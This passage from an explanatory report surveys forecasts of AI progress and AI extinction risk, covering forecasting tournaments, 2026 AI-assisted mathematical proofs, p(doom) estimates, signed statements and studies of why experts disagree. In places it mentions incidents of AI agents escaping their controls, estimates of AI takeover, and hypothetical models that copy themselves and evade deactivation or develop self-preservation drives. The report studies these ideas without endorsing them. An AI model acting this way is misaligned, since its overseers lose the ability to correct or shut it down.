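AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they are not independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%.

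The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups' overall scores were about equal. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, though the superforecasters were closer. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters expected slower technical change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. Their low forecasts for AI may reflect a general expectation that things change slowly more than any specific view about AI.

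Neither group did well against simple forecasting rules. The typical participant failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or a rule that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it still did not beat the rule that continued the trend.

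Participants' short-range accuracy did not correlate with their estimates of existential risk. That accuracy is an imprecise measure of judgement about AI, because the resolved questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and carbon capture, and a participant who forecast AI very well could have had a mediocre score overall.

The results on the AI questions alone favour the experts, the more worried group, who gave higher odds to both AI progress and extinction. But this is only one comparison between two groups, and the experts had done worse than the forecasters in Steinhardt's contests.

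### Forecasts for 2025

The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that it would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome. They were much more worried than the ESPAI respondents and expected HLMI much sooner.

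| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
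| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Epoch AI called it fairly close on OSWorld, based on a recorded score of 66.3%, but has since corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low. On Cybench the forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

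These forecasters look more accurate than the tournament's participants, but their task was easier. They predicted one year ahead instead of about three, and OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out around the time of the survey, had already scored 24% on FrontierMath.

Respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. Revenue was almost double the median forecast, only partly because the survey had given an outdated starting figure. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also greatly overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's biggest problem.

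The questions closest to catastrophic risk were about how dangerous OpenAI would rate its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate, and the respondents' written reasons support this, since many did not expect models to give non-experts much help with such weapons. But events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time, so this one result is weak evidence of poor judgement. Respondents also gave 60% and 65% chances that the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously would rise, and both did.

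People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

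On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

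The 2023 ESPAI respondents had expected this much later. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. For proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, they gave the same chance within 22 years, or by about 2045. These were the two most distant dates among 39 tasks. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house sooner, in 17 years.

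ESPAI's definition of success makes the miss look worse. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, even if nobody had attempted it or awarded a prize for it.

The respondents can be defended on two grounds. First, a forecast of even odds by 2050 puts half the probability on earlier years, so an early solution does not by itself refute it. Second, people did some of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's paper as joint work by mathematicians and AI models, following a strategy close to one that three other mathematicians had suggested.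 A respondent who imagined AI working entirely alone could say that the milestone has not been reached. This second defence would excuse an error of a few years, but hardly one of more than two decades.

The standing expert panel LEAP answered a similar question in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems by 2040, either alone or by substantially helping mathematicians (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A quarter of answers were below 30%, and a quarter were above 81%. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. The first solution came just over a year after the panel answered.

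LEAP's definition was looser than ESPAI's in one way, because AI assistance was enough if most of a panel of five mathematicians judged it original, important and probably indispensable. But it was also stricter, because the question resolves to "No" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that someone has found a solution. Before considering a solution for the prize, the institute requires publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

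Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP report, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the two-year rule made a "Yes" by the end of 2027 almost impossible. He gave it a 2% chance, rising to 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. If the other panellists reasoned in the same way, their 20% for 2030 could reflect fairly high expectations of AI's mathematical ability, combined with doubts that the two-year rule would be met in time. But the median expert gave 10% for 2027, five times Mayland's figure, so many of them had probably not applied the rule. If so, their low forecasts did underestimate AI.

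It isn't clear when the question will resolve. On 4 December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute, in *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called the announcement of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but defended its unhurried evaluation of solutions. LEAP's question requires a report that someone has found a solution, rather than the award of a prize, so the organisers might accept such a statement. If they wait for the prize, it can't come before the autumn of 2028, and the prize for the one problem solved earlier took about seven years. With a similar delay, the 2030 question would resolve "No", and experts who had given it a low probability would score well despite having misjudged the mathematics.

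Two questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus used other definitions. In November 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) requires an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's proof would not count for this question, because he guided the search himself.

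Demis Hassabis, who has a commercial interest in AI as the head of Google DeepMind, made one of the closest predictions. Mayland recalls him saying in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize problem. A rival company solved one about 20 months later. Mayland had expected the other panellists to give this remark more weight. Still, it is one success, and Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of AI companies have also predicted human-level or superhuman AI for dates between 2026 and 2029, most of which are still to come.

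### What the record implies about risk

Many low estimates of AI risk depend partly on the belief that very capable AI is a long way off. If the people who hold that belief have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, the belief deserves less weight, and so do the estimates that depend on it.

How much difference this makes depends on the rest of the estimate. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2070, gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance if it does, and sees no danger otherwise. Her total is 0.2%, close to the superforecasters' median. If the surprises of recent years persuade her to raise the 20% to 90%, her total rises to 0.9%, which is still below the AI experts' 2% to 3%. The record of past predictions doesn't show whether the 1% is right, because that depends on what such a system would try to do and whether people could stop it, and no benchmark measures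 either.

Some direct evidence also suggests that forecasting skill does not carry over easily between subjects. The 2025 forecasters, looking only a year ahead, were less than one percentage point off on FrontierMath but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's public participants with better forecasting records tended to give AI lower odds of solving a Millennium Prize problem, though the correlation was weak. If a good record does not reliably indicate accuracy on revenue or mathematics, it is probably even less reliable for extinction.

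Experts have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a historical tendency to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, and leaves open whether recent, shorter forecasts reflect evidence or the same habit. ESPAI's 2023 forecast put HLMI 24 years away, within that range. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that AI is advancing faster than researchers expected, but an AI that can prove difficult theorems may still be unable to do physical work such as wiring a house.

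A better test would compare people's estimates of AI risk with their accuracy on AI questions alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers say they want to identify the panellists who were most accurate about AI progress and see what they believe about other topics. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

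## Polls of safety specialists, personal estimates and signed statements

People who study AI risk professionally give much higher probabilities of catastrophe than conference authors or superforecasters do. The newest figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in the field. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and when they expected AGI, and 59 attendees agreed to have their answers published.

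| Question | Median | Mean | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2034 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
| Year with a 25% chance of AGI (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |

The lowest probability any of the 59 respondents gave was 5%, equal to the median answer to ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment. Nine respondents answered 70% or more.

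However, the Summit question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction from AI was half their median for extinction from any cause. If AI also made up only half of the Summit's 25%, that would still be 12.5%, two and a half times the ESPAI median. AI's share is probably larger in this group, although the group was not asked about it.

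The 25% is also not a chance of extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Nearly three-quarters of respondents expected at least even odds of this by 2035. The 2023 ESPAI respondents gave even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116. That question was stricter, since it covered every occupation, and the answers are more than two years older. But the gap of about 80 years probably also reflects a difference of opinion.

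Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and could be due to chance in a group this small. Expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Every respondent gave AGI at least even odds of arriving by 2045, which limited how much differences in timing could affect the estimates.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, which he thought represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured that outlook. Another critic named five other schools of thought, including academic machine learning and the campaign for a pause. An attendee judged that about half of them were decently represented.

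### Two polls from 2021

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran an earlier poll of specialists in 2021. He wrote to researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few other organisations, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean 40%) for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

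Another team polled 75 specialists in the same year, many from the same organisations. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The poll counted misuse of AI as well as systems going wrong, so its figures should have been higher than Bensinger's.

Part of the difference comes from who answered. MIRI's staff are unusually pessimistic, and the five who identified themselves in Bensinger's poll gave a mean of 80% on his second question. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the other poll. But without those five, Bensinger's mean would still be about 35%, so they explain less than a third of the gap.

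The answer format may explain some of the rest. Bensinger asked for any number, while the other team offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Respondents could easily have concluded from that list that low answers were normal. Bensinger suggested that his own poll may have had the opposite bias, because respondents knew he considered the risk high and some may have adjusted their answers towards his.

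Two polls of similar people in the same year therefore produced medians of 10% and 30%. Because results depend so much on the sample and the wording, the Summit's 25% cannot show whether specialists have become more or less worried since 2021.

### Better informed, or more worried to begin with?

Specialists may give high numbers because they know the arguments better than other researchers, who would then probably raise their own estimates if they studied the subject. Alternatively, people who were already worried may be more likely to become specialists, in which case the specialists' median mainly reflects which people choose to enter the field.

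Selection alone could produce a median not far below the Summit's 25%, as the ESPAI answers show. On the general question, 47% of the 2023 respondents answered 10% or more. If only those people would consider a career in AI safety, and none of them changed their estimate after starting one, their median would be the answer about three-quarters of the way up when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, which is at least 19%.

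The disagreement among specialists also suggests that knowledge is not the whole explanation. In Bensinger's poll, the median answer to the second question was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI. These are very small groups, but both work with the same arguments. If studying those arguments led people to a particular number, their answers should be closer together. Similarly, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament spent months reading the case for concern and hardly changed their estimates.

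But selection does not necessarily make specialists wrong, since some of them changed careers because an argument persuaded them. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that Tsimerman made this decision because he feared that AI could kill everyone and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

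Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, gives a reason why people outside the field may hold low estimates of extinction risk without having examined them. He avoided reading about the subject for some time, partly because he might then have to do something about it. He writes that until recently his objections were ones specialists had answered long ago. After reading more, he wants others to take the problem more seriously, but he is too uncertain to argue for a particular position. His case shows that studying the arguments can increase concern, but one such case, from a mathematician who chose to study them, is weak evidence about researchers in general.

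Both explanations are probably partly right, and existing polls cannot show how much each contributes. A better test would be to pay a random group of machine-learning researchers to spend a few weeks studying the best arguments from each side, then compare the change in their estimates with the change in a group that did not study them.

### Estimates with names attached

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was right and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

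News outlets put the number in headlines, such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger's post had 40 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected similar warnings from other current and former employees of AI companies.

The table gives some of the best-known estimates. Those of Yampolskiy, Musk, Amodei and Hinton come from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and Nanda's comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

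| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom) | None stated | Before September 2026 |
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher | About 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | "Catastrophic" outcome | None stated | Before September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, which owns xAI | About 20% | p(doom) | None stated | Before September 2026 |
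| Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer | 10% to 20% | p(doom) | None stated | August 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None stated | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun, deep-learning pioneer | No number | Human extinction | None stated | October 2026 |

Several of these estimates look alike but mean different things. Hubinger's 10% covers only one decade, so it is much more alarming than 10% with no time limit. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and if it stayed at that level until 2100, the total would be about 54%. Hubinger may well think that most of the danger falls within the next decade, in which case his total would be lower. By comparison, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 1.1% for extinction from AI by 2050.

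Shlegeris's estimate is far higher than Hubinger's, but it is for an AI takeover, which people might survive. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who puts the chance of literal extinction within 300 years of a takeover at about 25%. Multiplying Shlegeris's estimate by Greenblatt's gives about a 9% chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's minimum.

"More than 10%" and "at least 10%" are also lower limits. Someone who believed the chance was 60% could truthfully say either. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) describes Hubinger's answer as "better than one in 10 odds", which keeps the lower limit. A headline that shortened it to "a 10% chance" would misreport his minimum as his estimate.

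LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known sceptic. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The words "zero concerns" in the headline come from his comment on a different subject, a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls. He considers those incidents preventable and blames badly designed test environments. Scribner reports LeCun's view that any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison gives an upper limit only to readers who have an estimate of the probability of nuclear war.

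Hinton also calls such estimates guesses, but he gives one anyway. Many sceptics don't, so published lists of p(doom) underrepresent them, and the average of such a list is a poor guide to expert opinion. Some worried people decline too. Zeteo quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who does not know his probability of literal extinction but finds the current pace terrifying. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, although a loss of control need not kill everyone.

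Public estimates may also differ from private ones. Coxon says executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. After the 2021 poll, a reader compared Bensinger's results with about fifteen earlier estimates, most of them public, and found that only about three were higher than Bensinger's. Some people thought researchers gave lower figures in public to avoid seeming strange. But three other surveys, all anonymous, had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone does not explain the difference.

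Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. This would matter, if true, because senior staff see the newest systems and know the companies' plans. In ESPAI, highly cited researchers were about as worried as others, but few of them work at the leading companies. An anonymous poll of all employees, with results by seniority, could test Marks's claim. The replies to Coxon can't be used for this because colleagues who disagreed with him had less reason to post.

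### What signatories agree to

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gives no probability of extinction, though people often cite it as proof that experts consider extinction likely.

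Signing the statement means accepting that the risk is large enough to deserve serious effort, which does not require a high estimate. Even a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share of extra money despite their low estimates, so they could have signed without contradicting themselves. Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.99%, could have signed too. Someone who put the risk at 50% might still have refused, perhaps because the statement asked for no specific action.

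*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They agree that there is a "real risk" of AI progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They don't call for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

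The personal comments published with the statement show how much the signatories differ, which a count of signatures does not. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that coordination might be needed, and would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily.

The 1,171 signatures also don't establish what share of AI company employees agree, because nobody has said how many people could have signed. If 3,000 people were eligible, 39% signed, and if 30,000 were, about 4% did. The right total depends on whether one counts only researchers or all employees, and many Google and Meta employees do work unrelated to frontier AI.

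Even an exact headcount would not show how many specialists agree with a statement. Someone who did not sign may disagree, but may also have feared trouble at work, missed the statement or thought it too weak. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, later told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot", and that they should simply slow down. Some signatures may overstate support, since it is easier to agree with a statement that one's chief executive has signed. Sceptics can register their disagreement in a survey, even one with a 15% response rate, but not in a petition.

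The Fields medallists' letter of 11 September 2026 is sometimes grouped with these warnings because of its title. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes the full text and the names of the 25 medallists who first signed it. In AI safety, misalignment usually means that an AI system's goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. The letter's main complaint is that the goals of AI companies conflict with those of mathematicians. It appeared three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, at the end of a week that Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, calls perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics.

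The letter's signatories agree that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They say that rushed announcements leave no time to explain new methods or credit earlier work, and that mass-produced answers could replace the understanding people gain by looking for them. They also warn that other professions, and perhaps all of humanity, may face similar problems. The letter doesn't mention extinction or give any probabilities.

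Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports more than 7,000 signatures within a week. That total has no known denominator either, but the count of medallists nearly has one. Fewer than 70 people have ever won a Fields Medal, so the first 25 signatories make up more than a third of living medallists. The share who agree could be higher, since some of the others may never have seen a draft.

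In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the letter and shares the view that mathematics is in crisis. Perhaps his main reason for not signing is that the letter calls problem-solving only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding. He thinks many mathematicians, including himself, care more about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

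Tsimerman did not sign the letter either, although he is worried enough about extinction to have changed careers. He has since founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, and Gowers has joined its scientific advisory panel. The list of signatories is therefore an incomplete count of mathematicians worried about extinction, since it includes neither of them.

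## Why experts disagree about the risk

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because the questions differ, but people who answer the same question still disagree enormously. Researchers have tested three possible explanations for this, and none accounts for much of the gap. Sceptics might not know the arguments for concern, the two sides might misunderstand each other, or they might expect different things from AI in the next few years.

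### Familiarity with AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether sceptics know less about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements.

The safety terms included instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. In the survey's results, 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. The other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term.

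Field gives the share who agreed with each statement only for the whole sample. For each group, the table shows the average score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Share agreeing, everyone | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
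| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
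| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they differ much more on whether people could still turn such systems off.

Field finds that the answers form two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off and that the risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to try to preserve itself and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

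These are clusters of beliefs, and many respondents do not fit neatly into either. The share who agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and the share who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them add up to 120%, so if nearly everyone rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

People who knew the safety terms were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so this knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

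The safety researchers may explain part of this pattern. Their average scores are all exact sevenths, so there were probably only seven of them. Most came through one Cambridge fellowship programme, which also supported the survey. None of the seven can have agreed with the statement about turning AIs off, since their average score was 1.29. If all seven were among the 26 or so people who knew about scalable oversight, then about 21% of the other 19 agreed, compared with 15% of the whole group.

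Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and worry cannot establish this, because people who were already worried may have sought out the research.

The survey also included an experiment that could have shown cause and effect. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

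Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also read for only five minutes, which is a poor substitute for studying the subject.

### What researchers said when pressed

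Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, gave researchers more time to consider the arguments. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 of them, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and interviewees were paid, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which contains the first 11. The invitation did not mention AI safety, but few people accepted, and Gates thinks the low acceptance rate biased the sample towards friendly people.

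Gates asked about two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or restricted.

Interviewees were split on both arguments. Of the 95 people who responded to the first, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both.

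Some who rejected the first argument expected normal AI development to solve the problem. Others thought that testing would catch faults before release, that designers would not choose such a badly specified goal, or that AI need not be perfectly aligned. Several pointed out that humans are not aligned with one another. The most common objections to the second argument were that designers would not create such an incentive and that people or other AI systems would be watching.

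Many researchers were willing to reconsider their views. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Of 58 people asked whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, 41% said yes, though Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed theirs. Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it.

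These figures suggest that conversation can have more effect than a short text. But they are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" may not mean greater concern. People who had heard of AI alignment before the interview were only slightly more likely to accept the first argument, so unfamiliarity does not seem to explain much here either.

### Eight weeks of argument between opponents

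In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised an eight-week discussion between 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all of them had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's earlier persuasion tournament. The concerned group were safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

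Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined the term more narrowly than most, as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under AI control would not count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. By the end, both groups could describe the other side's best arguments much as that side did.

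The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected.

Since the two groups understood each other fairly well, the organisers looked for disagreements about the near future. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The organisers collected forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030.

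A good crux must have a reasonable chance of going either way, and the answer must make a difference. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at p and the chance of some event at c, and would revise the risk to p₁ if the event happened and p₀ if it did not. The study measured the value of learning the answer as

c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

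D is the expected improvement in a forecaster's score from replacing p with q, if q is the better estimate. For example, someone might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and see a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if this happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. Learning whether it happened would give her about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

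The crux that did most to bring the sides together was a very similar question about whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a project like it would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

The study illustrates the question's effect with the pair of opponents who had the median result. The sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, the sceptic will go up to only 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, widening the gap between them. If it is no, the concerned participant will come down to 19.4%. Both think "no" is more likely, so on average they expect the gap to shrink, but only by about one percentage point out of nearly 23.

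Another crux was whether AI would find the key steps in solving a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few other famous mathematical problems by 2030. It appears to have done so with the AI-assisted proofs of 2026. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group thought it mattered much. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, so it gives neither side much reason to adopt the other's view.

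For both the concerned participants and the sceptics, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question would not change their estimates.

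No single crux explained much of the disagreement. Several together might explain more, but the organisers did not ask participants what they would think if multiple surprising things happened at once.

### Agreement about power, disagreement about time

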